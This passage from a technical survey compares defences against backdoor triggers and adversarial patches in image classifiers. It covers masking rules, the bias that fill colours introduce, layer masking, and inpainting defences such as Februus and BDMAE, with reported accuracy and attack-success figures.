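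Xiang and colleagues used a vision transformer and certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% without the defence. They can handle two patches by using every pair of masks instead of single masks, but this multiplies the number of queries. Certified accuracy also fell to 45.8% on a sample of 500 ImageNet images, for two patches each covering 1% of the image.

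The next table compares how often each method has to run the model.

| Method | Access to the model | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Weights and gradients | One, plus one pass backwards for the gradients |
| Sliding a 3 by 3 blocker over 32 by 32 pixels | Label only | 900 |
| Sliding a 30 by 30 blocker over 224 by 224 pixels | Label only | 38,025 |
| NEO | Label only, plus clean images | Up to 400 during the search, before the pasting test |
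| Double masking with 36 masks | Label only | 36 if all agree, at most 1,296 |

On clean ImageNet images, double masking with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds per image, about 40 times as long as the undefended transformer. With four masks it took 79 milliseconds, but the masks had to be larger and certified accuracy dropped to 44.3%.

### Double masking against backdoors

Sun and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to backdoored networks. On CIFAR-10, the triggers were white or coloured patches from 1 by 1 to 3 by 3 pixels, which a rectangular mask covers easily. They tested the original rule and a variant of their own that takes a majority vote when the predictions are inconsistent:

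| | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.3% | 0.9% | 99.0% |
| Original agreement rule | 89.9% | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| Majority-vote variant | 57.6% | 86.1% | 1.9% |

The original rule failed on more than half the triggered images, even though some mask should have covered the trigger every time. Sun and colleagues attribute this to noisy predictions, which are labels that match neither the true class nor the attacker's target. Once the right mask has removed the trigger, the rule still requires all the second-round labels to agree. If a single second mask hides an important part of a dog and the classifier outputs "frog", the defence rejects the correct label and returns the first-round majority, which is the attacker's label.

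Unanimity is hard to achieve. If each second-round label were correct 98% of the time, independently of the others, all 36 would be correct only about 48% of the time. This is just an illustration, since real errors cluster on difficult images. The figures in the table fit the explanation. Recovered accuracy and attack success add up to 98.9%, so when the rule failed, it nearly always returned the target label.

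The majority vote restores so many triggered images because it tolerates a few stray labels. Its clean accuracy is poor, probably because a mask that produces a dissenting label on a clean image usually hides the object, and adding a second mask doesn't bring the object back. A vote among those results can easily confirm the wrong label, whereas the stricter rule would have rejected it and returned the majority label, which is usually correct on a clean image. Since the dissenting label is right on triggered images but wrong on clean ones, the defence has to tell the two kinds of image apart, which it can do only if the model's labels are stable under masking.

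On these figures, the variant labels more images correctly overall only if more than about 43% of incoming images carry a trigger, so the original rule would be better in most deployments. The same trade-off appeared on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the original rule had 78.9% clean accuracy and 43.4% recovered accuracy, while the variant had 52.1% and 78.0%.

Xiang and colleagues got around the instability by blacking out random squares in the training images. This raised certified accuracy for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 39.4% to 78.8%, and on photographs of house numbers from 0.9% to 65.3%. A defender who has received a finished model can't do this, so the figures without this training are more relevant to backdoors.

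Later work on double masking has mostly focused on adversarial patches. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) focuses on training. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to feature maps inside the network, so the earlier layers don't have to run again for every mask, but this requires access to the model's internals. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that name every object in an image, and still ranks PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for classifiers that return a single label.

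For backdoors, the region-by-region defence of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy doesn't require unanimity, so one stray prediction can't hand the decision back to the attacker.

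## What black, grey and other constant fills do to a classifier

After a defence chooses which pixels to mask, it has to replace them with something, because a convolutional network's filters need a number in every cell. The simplest replacement is a constant colour meant to carry no information. This occasionally works, as with handwritten digits on a black background, where a black square in an empty corner changes nothing. But in a street photograph, a black square adds a dark shape with four sharp edges, which can raise or lower the score of any class.

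The best measurements of this effect come from interpretability research, which tries to explain models' predictions. Researchers hide parts of an image and record how the prediction changes, much as a query-based defence does. But they tested ordinary models rather than backdoored ones, and they often hid far more of the image than a defence would.

### Two meanings of "zero fill"

Before an image reaches the network, software usually normalises each colour channel: it subtracts the channel's mean over the training set and divides by the standard deviation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual ImageNet figures for the red channel are a mean of 0.485 and a deviation of 0.229. That gives:

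- Black: (0 − 0.485) / 0.229 ≈ −2.12
- Mean colour: (0.485 − 0.485) / 0.229 = 0
- White: (1 − 0.485) / 0.229 ≈ 2.25

Black is therefore almost as extreme an input as white, while the dataset's mean colour, a slightly brownish grey, becomes 0.

"Zero fill" turns the hidden pixels black if the program multiplies the image by (1 − m) before normalising it, and mean grey if it multiplies afterwards. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) write zero fill as (1 − m) * x, which fits either order, and use the dataset mean as the constant in their experiments. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) state that their zero-valued patches are black.

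Even a normalised 0 isn't neutral. The idea that it is comes from models that only add up weighted pixels, where a pixel of 0 contributes nothing to any score. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, object that real networks also add constants, and that a defence or a debugging tool masks only part of the image. A grey patch in a bright sky, for example, is darker than the pixels around it.

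Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, gave a convolutional network, ResNet50V2, images that consisted only of fill. If the fill carried no information, every class should have scored about the same. For most of the fills, however, the network confidently predicted particular classes.

They also compared eleven fills, including black, the mean and median colours, noise and shuffled pixels. They measured how far each fill lowered the class scores and how unusual the filled image was, judged by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. Fills that lowered the scores more also made the image more unusual. Picard and colleagues got a better trade-off by computing an image for each model that brings the activity just before the final layer to zero. These images differed greatly from model to model, so a fill that is neutral for one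 classifier may not be for another.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports that test results on medical images also varied with the fill value, with no clear criterion for choosing one.

### Lost content, colour and shape

A mask can change a prediction because it hides content, because it adds a colour that wasn't there, or because its outline resembles something the classifier recognises. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) separate these three effects in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. A defence should change predictions only by hiding the trigger. The colour and outline effects together make up what Jain and colleagues call missingness bias.

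The fill colour can push the prediction towards a specific wrong class. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out the bird in photographs of prairie grouse, ResNet-50 often predicted "black grouse", a related species. It classified blacked-out bee-eaters, which are colourful, as kites or vultures.

A mask's shape can also help the classifier, since a black mask cut exactly to the outline of a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. To measure this, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut each object-shaped mask into four quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. This kept the mask's area and colour the same, but its outline no longer matched the object. It also uncovered parts of the object, which should have raised accuracy. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy rose much less with black or grey than with their own masking method, which suggests that the classifier had been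 using the outline to identify the class. For T-shirts, breaking up the mask could even lower accuracy.

The shape of a mask can leak information about an image's class. Rong and colleagues took masks from saliency maps of CIFAR-10 images and trained a network on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A deployed classifier has had no training in reading masks, so the 80% figure is an upper limit on what it could infer from their shape. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses the correction that Rong and colleagues designed for this leak.

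This is a reason for a defence to use a plain square of fixed size, which reveals little except its position, rather than a mask that closely follows the saliency map.

A constant fill can also create a sharp edge at its border, and no single constant avoids this on every image. Many filters in the early layers respond to abrupt changes in brightness. A very simple one subtracts each pixel from its neighbour, so it returns about 0 on a smooth surface. On a light surface with a normalised red value of 0.5, it returns 0.5 − (−2.12) = 2.62 at the border with a black square and only 0.5 at the border with a grey one. On a dark surface with a value of −1.5, black gives the weaker response, at 0.62 compared with a magnitude of 1.5 for grey.

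Balasubramanian and Feizi saw such a border inside ResNet-50. When they set a central square to zero in every layer, activity along the square's top edge was unusually strong after the first block of layers. They suspect that edge-sensitive filters caused this, and their later comparison supports the explanation.

### Scattered masks read as crosswords

Jain and colleagues tested missingness bias on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. They divided each image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them, either in random order or starting with the most or least salient. For ResNet-50, they blacked the patches out. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they deleted the patches from the input.

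With half the patches blacked out at random, ResNet-50 often predicted one of a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Depending on which patches were missing, it labeled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. These answers make some sense, because scattered black squares look like a crossword. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the network's new labels were unrelated to the original ones. The labels changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first, so lost content can't be the main cause.

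Replacing black with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel hardly improved the results. Other convolutional networks showed the same bias. ResNet-50 also changed its labels faster than the transformer on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels.

The bias was weaker with very large patches, so the crossword effect should be small when a defence covers one compact region, such as a single square. It could return when a defence masks many small regions at once, or when thresholding a saliency map leaves scattered fragments.

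Even compact masks can change a classifier's answers. In another test, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether each model still named the same objects in the rest of the scene. Blacking out the people changed ResNet-50's answers more than deleting the people's patches changed the transformer's.

The same bias can mislead a defence that searches for the trigger by covering regions and checking whether the label changes. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, an interpretability tool that scores regions in a similar way, with eight fill colours. On ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions overlapped between colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would. LIME hides many regions at once, so a search with one small blocker should be less affected. Even so, a label that changes under only one colour is weak evidence of a trigger.

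### Dropping tokens in a vision transformer

A vision transformer can classify an image with a region left out, so the region doesn't need a fill. The model first turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its attention layers accept any number of tokens, so the defender can delete those that touch the region and pass on the rest with their original positions. The attention layers then receive no fill colour and no artificial border.

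Deleting whole patches is less precise than masking individual pixels. A 30 by 30 trigger that isn't aligned with the grid can touch nine 16 by 16 patches, so deleting them all removes 2,304 pixels to hide 900. That is still less than 5% of a 224 by 224 image.

In the ImageNet experiments, ViT-S usually kept its original label even when dropping tokens removed large parts of the image. When the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one, and the predictions stayed spread evenly over the classes. Blacking out pixels biased ViT-S more than dropping tokens did, but much less than it biased ResNet-50. The transformer's own robustness therefore accounts for a good part of the difference between ViT-S with dropped tokens and ResNet-50 with blacked-out pixels. It may also be one reason why the black-square defence of Subramanya and colleagues reduced ViT-Base's clean accuracy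 so little.

Dropping tokens requires changing how the model runs, so a defender who can only submit images has to fill the hole with something.

### Measuring and correcting the skew

Transformers can still fail badly with black patches. Sridhar and colleagues describe one that detected a tumour in a brain scan but classified the scan as healthy when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Across many scans, the errors also tended towards "healthy", even when the masks avoided the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

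They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking. If p(c) is the share of clean images that get class c, and q(c) is the share after masking, then

bias = Σ_c q(c) * ln(q(c) / p(c))

The bias is 0 when masking leaves the share of images given each label unchanged. If a model labels 50% of clean scans "healthy" before masking and 80% after, the bias is 0.8 * ln(1.6) + 0.2 * ln(0.4), or about 0.19. A defender can compute this on clean images without knowing their true labels. However, the measure misses errors that cancel out. If masking changes ten predictions from cat to dog and ten from dog to cat, the bias is still 0.

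One remedy leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its class scores, multiplying them by a matrix and adding a constant to each. The matrix and constants are fitted so that the corrected label for a masked image matches the model's label for the unmasked one. Ten classes need only 110 fitted numbers, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes need about a million, which makes overfitting a risk. On medical data, the correction was often as good as retraining the model, whereas filling with the mean colour gave inconsistent results. The correction worked best when fitted separately for each fraction of the image masked.

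A masking defence could use this correction if the model returns its class scores and the defender has some clean images. However, the experiments did not include a backdoored model, and a correction fitted only on clean images does not account for how a half-covered trigger changes the scores.

### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi tried to give convolutional networks something like token dropping. Their method, layer masking, keeps track of the hidden region through the network instead of painting it once at the start. It works as follows:

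1. Set the hidden cells to zero.
2. Give each hidden cell next to the visible area the average of its visible neighbours. Repeat this inwards until the padded strip is as wide as the layer's filter.
3. Run the layer on the padded grid.
4. Update the mask. An output cell counts as hidden only if all the input cells it draws on were hidden.
5. Repeat with the next layer.
6. When the network averages each feature map near the end, average over the visible cells only.

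The second step is called neighbour padding. If a hidden cell touches three visible cells with values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, it gets 0.5, and the next cell inwards can then use that value. The calculation never uses the content of the hidden region, and there is no sudden jump at the region's border in the values the filters process.

To compare fills, Balasubramanian and Feizi removed more and more of each ImageNet image and plotted ResNet-50's accuracy against the share removed. The area under this curve is the average accuracy over the whole range, from an intact image to an empty one:

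| Fill | 16 by 16 patches, random order | 16 by 16 patches, most salient first | Irregular segments, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.395 |
| Mean grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.463 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.551 |

With black and grey fills, removing random patches did more damage than removing the most salient ones. The pattern of the removed patches could explain this better than the lost content, because salient patches tend to form one connected block while random patches are scattered. With layer masking, removing the salient patches does more damage, as expected if lost content drives the damage. The gap between the fills is also much smaller for irregular segments, so for a defence that covers one region, the gain from layer masking should be smaller than the first column suggests.

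Most of the gain comes from the soft border. Averaged over all segment types and removal orders, the area was 0.440 for grey, 0.450 for layer masking with zeros instead of neighbour padding, and 0.560 for the full method. Another technique, partial convolution, gives extra weight to the filter outputs along the border, but it scored 0.192 on random patches, hardly better than black.

For the smallest triggers, layer masking is close to an ordinary fill. In a plain stack of 3 by 3 filters, a 3 by 3 hole disappears from the mask after two layers, because every output then depends on at least one visible pixel. The network in effect classifies an image with the hole filled by neighbouring colours. A defender could produce that image without access to the network's layers.

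### Models trained with grey patches

The ranking changes if the network was trained on images containing the fill. Some training recipes cover random parts of the images with grey to make the model more robust. For a ResNet-50 trained this way, the area for random patches was 0.723 with grey, 0.651 with black and 0.605 with layer masking. For EfficientNet, another convolutional network trained with grey patches, it was 0.661 with grey, 0.561 with layer masking and 0.252 with black.

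Grey is therefore the better default of the two constants. It beat black on ResNet-50 with or without this training, and on EfficientNet choosing black would have greatly reduced accuracy. *OASIC* (2026) also uses uniform grey to cover smoke, plants and other things in front of an object before classifying it. This is close to what a trigger defence does, except that no attacker put those things there.

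Training with grey patches doesn't remove the effect of the mask's shape. Balasubramanian and Feizi found signs that their ResNet-50 still used the mask's outline to recognise sunglasses and megaliths after such training.

Jain and colleagues also retrained their models with half the patches removed. This greatly reduced the bias in ResNet-50 but made little difference to the transformer, which already had little bias. Someone defending a downloaded model may not know how it was trained, but can mask some clean images with black and with grey and compare the results.

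### Blur, noise and local averages

Blurring the region instead of filling it with a constant colour avoids hard edges and keeps its rough colours. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) replaced the unimportant pixels in an image with either blur or grey, then compared a transformer's internal summary of the result with its summary of the original. Over ten images, the average similarity was 0.918 with blur and 0.740 with grey, where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison favours blur, because the method had also used blur as the fill when choosing which pixels to keep. Jain and colleagues also found less missingness bias with blur, but noted that a person could still roughly tell what a fully blurred image showed.

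That leftover information is a minor flaw in interpretability work but a serious one in a defence, because it can preserve the trigger. Jain and colleagues blurred with a window 21 pixels wide. At the centre of a 30 by 30 trigger, that window contains only trigger pixels, so the middle of a plain yellow square would come out unchanged. A 3 by 3 trigger would be diluted much more, since its nine pixels would mix with more than 400 others. Blur is risky unless the window is much larger than the trigger.

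Noise, by contrast, retains nothing of the hidden pixels, but it puts a sharp change between almost every pair of neighbouring pixels. In the ImageNet tests, random pixel colours were about as harmful as black. *IBO* (2024) describes a gentler variant that draws each pixel's value from the image's own range of intensities, which keeps the overall mix of colours but not their arrangement.

Local averages look like the best simple compromise. Rong and colleagues require each missing pixel to equal a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

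pixel = (1/6) * (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) * (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to 1. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, their equations depend on each other, so a program solves them together and then adds a little random noise. The result is a smooth patch that blends into its surroundings. A small network that Rong and colleagues trained to spot filled pixels made almost no mistakes with a constant fill and many more with this fill. The method is also fast, taking 33 seconds for a full evaluation of one saliency method, compared with 18 seconds for a constant fill.

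Filling with local averages requires a mask that covers the whole trigger. If the trigger is a white 5 by 5 square and the mask hides only the 3 by 3 block in its middle, all the pixels around the hole are white, so the averages fill it with white and restore the trigger almost perfectly. A grey fill would at least break up the pattern. Neighbour padding has the same weakness, so a defender who uses either method should make the mask somewhat larger than the suspected region.

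### A fill that resembles the trigger

Many triggers in the literature are plain squares of one colour, and a constant fill usually is too. If the trigger were a black square, a defence that filled with black would put something very like the trigger on every image it processed, including the clean ones. An attacker who knew the defence could deliberately choose a trigger that matched the fill.

A backdoor can evidently respond to patterns other than the one the attacker planted, so a fill may activate it without matching the trigger exactly. The claim about fills is an inference from two findings rather than a measured result. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) built working triggers for backdoored classifiers without knowing the original ones. They generated images that fooled a smoothed version of the classifier,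 then reused colours or cropped pieces from them. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) recovered families of candidate triggers for 51 black-and-white 3 by 3 patterns, and some families fell into several distinct groups. Retraining the models on the recovered triggers cut the success rate of the original ones from above 92% to below 9.1%.

A defender can test possible fill colours by pasting squares of each on clean images and counting the predicted labels. If one colour sends many different images to the same class, it may be close to the trigger, although an ordinary classifier can also associate a colour with a class, as in the black grouse example. In either case, the defender should choose another fill.

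## Filling the hole with generated content

Inpainting fills the hole with content that a generative model predicts from the rest of the image. If a sticker covered part of a stop sign, for example, the model might draw more red paint and the missing part of a letter. The classifier then receives something close to an ordinary photograph, whereas a constant fill leaves a flat block and local averages leave a smooth patch.

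An inpainting generator receives only the pixels outside the mask, so its fill adds no new evidence about the image and can't recover what the mask hid. The fill can still help, because it removes the disturbance that a black or grey block causes and adds what the generator learned from other images, such as what a stop sign usually looks like. But if the visible pixels fit two labels equally well, the fill is a guess, and the classifier can't distinguish it from a real part of the photograph.

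### Februus

Februus, the defence of Doan and colleagues, puts every image through the same five steps:

1. Run the image through the classifier and compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted label.
2. Put every pixel above a threshold in the mask.
3. Cover the masked region with a grey box.
4. Have a generator replace the box with new content.
5. Classify the restored image.

The defender sets the threshold once for each task. Doan and colleagues removed as much of the image as they could while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out test images below 2%. On a heatmap scaled from 0 to 1, this gave thresholds of 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and for faces, 0.8 for German road signs and 0.5 for Belgian ones. Choosing the threshold this way requires labelled images, although training the generator does not.

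The Februus generator produces fills and trains against two other networks, called critics, which score how real the results look. This arrangement is called a generative adversarial network. The global critic scores the whole image, so it can penalise a fill that doesn't match its surroundings. The local critic scores only the filled region, so it can penalise a blurry patch that would hardly affect a score for the whole image.

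To train the generator, the defender covers regions of random size and position in clean images with grey masks and has the generator fill them. The defender can then compare the generated content with the original pixels.

Write x for a real image, M for the mask (1 at hidden pixels), G(x, M) for the generator's output, x̃ for the filled image, D for a critic's score and E for an average over training images. Each critic learns by minimising

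L_critic = E[D(x̃)] − E[D(x)] + λ * E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

The first two terms push the critic's scores down for filled images and up for real ones. In the last term, x̂ is a random blend of a real and a filled image. This term keeps the critic's score from changing too abruptly between the two, which makes training more stable. The generator minimises

L_pixel = E[‖M * (G(x, M) − x)‖²]

L_generator = L_pixel − γ * (E[D_global(x̃)] + E[D_local(x̃)])

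The numbers λ and γ set the weights of the extra terms. L_pixel measures how far the fill is from the true pixels, and the other terms reward fills that the critics score as real.

Pixel error alone isn't enough to train the generator. Suppose a hidden pixel is dark (0.2) in half of the images that match the visible part and light (0.8) in the other half. Guessing 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.09 every time, while guessing either real value gives 0.18 on average. A generator trained only on L_pixel would therefore produce a grey that occurs in none of these images. The critics push it towards one of the real values, which makes the fill sharper but no more likely to be right.

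Neither loss involves the classifier. Doan and colleagues suggest that the results could improve if the generator were trained on labelled images, with the classifier's accuracy on filled images as an extra goal.

### The 10% figure

Doan and colleagues justify restoring the removed region by saying that leaving it unfilled degrades the classifier's performance "by as much as 10%". But neither their experiments nor their three appendices include a run with the region left unfilled, so readers can't tell which dataset the figure comes from, how large the masks were or whether the images contained triggers.

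The figure is plausible for some networks, since the black-square defence lowered ResNet50's clean accuracy by about that much. But without a test that keeps the masks and changes only the fill, Februus's results don't show how much the generator contributed.

### What Februus achieved

Doan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images for each classifier. They digitally added triggers that included a flower, a Post-it note, small flags on shirts and a facial tattoo. The flower on CIFAR-10 measured 8 by 8 pixels, or a sixteenth of the image.

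| Dataset | Attack success, before and after | Recovered accuracy | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% → 0.25% | 90.08% | 90.79% → 90.18% |
| German road signs | 100% → 0.00% | 96.64% | 96.78% → 95.13% |
| Belgian road signs | 100% → 0.12% | 96.98% | 97.04% → 95.60% |
| Faces (VGGFace2) | 100% → 0.00% | 91.78% | 91.86% → 91.79% |

Recovered accuracy came within one percentage point of the original clean accuracy on all four datasets. The losses on clean images were small partly because Doan and colleagues chose the thresholds to limit them.

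On both sets of road signs, the defended classifier did better on triggered images than on clean ones. When the mask covers a trigger, it hides pixels whose original content was already lost, so filling them can only help. On a clean image, the heatmap probably peaks on the sign itself, so the mask hides a part that the classifier could have used.

Februus did worse against a backdoor that works only for some true classes. Doan and colleagues built one whose trigger worked for 50 of the 170 people in the face dataset. Februus reduced attack success from 97.95% to 15.24%, and recovered accuracy was 83.61%. They could have reduced attack success further only by giving up more accuracy. The result may be weaker because the target label here depends on the face as well as the trigger, which could spread the heatmap over both.

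They also tried to train a backdoored model whose trigger would not show up in the heatmap. A strong penalty on the heatmap lowered both the model's accuracy and the attack's success, and average confidence fell below 20%. Noppel and colleagues later succeeded, so the difficulty may have been specific to this attempt.

On a desktop graphics card, Februus took about 30 milliseconds per face image and roughly 6 to 8 milliseconds per image on the simpler tasks.

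### BDMAE

BDMAE (Blind Defense with Masked AutoEncoder) is Sun and colleagues' label-only defence. Unlike Februus, it doesn't need a generator trained on images like those in the task.

A masked autoencoder is a vision transformer trained to rebuild whole images from a few visible patches. Sun and colleagues used two public models trained on ImageNet, a Base version with 12 encoder layers and a Large version with 24. Both divide a 224 by 224 image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. The defence enlarges smaller images to fit and shrinks the result afterwards, but keeps the original pixels wherever nothing was masked.

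BDMAE uses the autoencoder to find the trigger as well as to fill the hole. It first hides a random 75% of the patches, leaving 49 visible, then restores the image and classifies the result. It does this 25 times, in five rounds of five. The visible patches are usually enough to rebuild the general content, so a clean image tends to keep its label. A trigger is unrelated to its surroundings, so the autoencoder is unlikely to redraw it once it is completely hidden.

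From these trials, each patch p gets two scores. For the dissimilarity score, the defence assembles one image per round entirely from restored patches and compares it with the original:

S_image(p) = average over the five rounds of (1 − SSIM(p))

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images within small windows, and equals 1 for a perfect match. A patch that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce has a low SSIM and gets a high score.

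The label score counts how often hiding the patch coincided with a change of label:

S_label(p) = (1/25) * Σ_j m_j(p) * c_j

Here m_j(p) is 1 if mask number j hid the patch, and c_j is 1 if the label changed under that mask.

Suppose a trigger fits inside one patch, 19 of the 25 masks hide it, and the label changes in exactly those 19 trials. The trigger's patch scores 19/25, or 0.76. But each mask hides three quarters of the image, so a harmless patch is also hidden in about 14 of those 19 trials and scores about 0.57. The gap is narrow, and random variation between masks can make the two patches even harder to tell apart.

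The label score also weakens as the trigger grows. A random 75% mask completely hides a four-patch trigger about 31% of the time, but a nine-patch trigger only about 7% of the time. If any visible part of the trigger is enough to keep the target label, the label rarely changes. The dissimilarity score, by contrast, works poorly on tiny triggers because they hardly affect it. On CIFAR-10 with a trigger of a single coloured pixel, the Base version recovered 73.4% of the labels with the dissimilarity score alone and 91.0% with the label score alone.

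### Refining the scores and combining the fills

Triggers are usually connected patterns, so BDMAE refines each score by testing groups of neighbouring patches. It takes the highest-scoring patches as candidates and selects half of them, starting with the top one. Each later choice is the patch with the largest value of

(S(p) + 0.5 * a(p)) * r

where a(p) is 1 if the patch sits directly above, below or beside one already chosen, and r is a random number between 0 and 1. The random factor stops the defence from testing the same group every time.

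The defence hides the chosen half of the candidate patches, restores the picture and classifies it. If the label changes, each chosen patch gains 0.05 and every other candidate loses 0.05. If the label stays the same, the defence swaps the two adjustments. Each of the ten repetitions can widen the gap between a trigger patch and a harmless candidate by 0.1, so two that do so widen it by 0.2, which is more than the 0.19 gap in the example.

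BDMAE then averages the two refined scores for each patch and applies five thresholds, from 0.6 down to 0.4. If the lowest threshold would mask more than a quarter of the patches, the defence raises all five until it no longer does. For each threshold, it masks the patches that score above it and restores the image, then averages the restored versions of each masked patch. A patch that scores 0.7 is averaged over five restorations, while one that scores 0.42 is restored only once. Patches that are never masked keep their original pixels.

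With its default settings, BDMAE makes about 47 label requests per image: one for the original, 25 for the random masks, 20 for refining the two scores and one for the final answer. It also runs the autoencoder about 50 times. Double masking with 36 masks needs between 36 and 1,296 label requests.

### Why BDMAE loses more on ImageNet

Sun and colleagues tested triggers from a single pixel to 3 by 3 pixels and, on the larger images, icons of 15 by 15 pixels. These are the averages for the Large version:

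| Dataset | Classes | Image width | Clean accuracy, before and after | Recovered accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 | 93.3% → 92.7% | 0.9% → 91.1% |
| German road signs | 43 | 32 | 98.5% → 98.4% | 1.4% → 96.0% |
| Faces (VGGFace2) | 170 | 224 | 95.5% → 92.9% | 0.0% → 91.8% |
| ImageNet10 | 10 | 224 | 89.5% → 83.9% | 9.7% → 83.7% |
| ImageNet50 | 50 | 224 | 84.0% → 72.6% | 0.5% → 76.1% |
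| ImageNet100 | 100 | 224 | 82.3% → 69.5% | 0.2% → 73.9% |

On CIFAR-10, BDMAE corrects more errors than it causes even when only 1% of incoming images carry a trigger. On ImageNet100, about 15% of images must carry one, because the defence lowers clean accuracy by nearly 13 points. The same treatment lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor from 82.7% to 69.8%, so the backdoor doesn't cause the drop.

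Part of the loss comes from the dissimilarity score. The SSIM windows are effectively about 5 pixels wide, which is enough to cover a recognisable part of the object in a 32 by 32 image but may cover only a few blades of grass in a 224 by 224 image. The autoencoder can draw grass there but can't reproduce the same blades, so the clean patch looks suspicious and the defence replaces it. When Sun and colleagues used the label score alone on ImageNet100, clean accuracy was about 73.4%, which suggests that the dissimilarity score accounts for about 4 of the 13 points.

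Dropping that score also improved recovery in this test, from 71.4% to 76.3% for one icon. But all the triggers were small, which favors the label score, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger's size has a reason to keep both scores.

Across the three ImageNet subsets, which use the same image size, the loss of clean accuracy grows from 5.6 points with 10 classes to 11.4 with 50 and 12.8 with 100. With more classes, the correct label more often depends on a detail, such as the markings that separate one grouse from another. The autoencoder may restore a convincing bird without the markings of the right species. The faces are an exception, with the most classes but a loss of only 2.6 points. Perhaps a person's identity shows in enough parts of the face that the classifier can work without some of them.

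A better generator can improve clean accuracy. On ImageNet100, it was 59.0% with the Base autoencoder and 69.5% with the Large one, but on CIFAR-10 the two differed by only 0.2 points. Current generators might reduce the accuracy loss further, but they can't recover details that appeared only under the mask.

### Newer inpainting defences

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still uses Februus as its example of a defence that locates a trigger and fills the region. Newer defences more often use general-purpose generators. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy fill regions of large photographs with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that takes a text prompt. For small images, they use Telea's algorithm, an older method based on local averages.

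Stable Diffusion takes 5.87 seconds per fill, while Telea's algorithm takes 0.02 seconds. A photograph in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's ten-class ImageNet subset has about 50 regions to test, so filling each one with Stable Diffusion would take about five minutes. To reduce the number of fills, the defence stores a numerical summary of every region it has tested and reuses the result when a similar region appears. After 1,000 photographs, only 28% of regions still needed a new fill, which would still take over a minute per image at the measured speed. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy elsewhere report about 7 seconds per image, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

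Filling the hole with a modern generator still reduced accuracy on clean images. With a 3 by 3 trigger on the ImageNet subset, attack success fell from 96.03% to 5.98%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.12% to 78.68%. This 6.4-point loss is similar to BDMAE's on ten ImageNet classes, though the classes and networks differ.

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) applies the same kinds of fill to CLIP, a model that labels an image by finding the caption whose numerical representation is closest to the image's own. The defence looks for regions whose removal shifts the image's representation and weakens its match with the predicted captions. In the best cases, attack success fell to 1.05% and clean accuracy was 86.34%.

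*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves clean images unchanged unless a detector fires. It protects models that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. The detector uses the model's internal activity, so this defence needs more access to the model than BDMAE does. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 simulated episodes without a trigger for each of two attacks.

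Fu and colleagues also tested a real robot arm with a purple wooden block as the trigger. In a block-stacking task, the backdoored robot succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts without the trigger, 1 of 30 with it, and 24 of 30 with the trigger present and the defence on. In a task with toy strawberries, the corresponding counts were 17, 1 and 15.

Outside classification, *MROP* (2026) describes a defence for image transmission that blanks the trigger region and then optimises its content to fit the surrounding pixels.

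### How a generated fill can fail

A generator can invent a detail that changes the label. If a mask hides the first digit of a speed limit, the remaining zero could belong to 30, 50 or 80. A grey box leaves the digit missing, while a generated "8" may give the classifier strong evidence for the wrong sign. Sun and colleagues saw errors of this kind when they tested a method that regenerates whole images. It altered facial features and sometimes failed to restore the digits on road signs.

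The risk grows with the size of the masked regions. In one test on ImageNet photographs, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy loosened the limit on which regions their defence could fill. The average number of regions rose only from 49 to 53, but clean accuracy fell from 78.5% to 38.2%. The extra regions were presumably the largest ones, which often contain the main object. Their suggested prompt for CLIP could make this worse because it specifies "realistic background", which directs the generator to replace a masked object with background.

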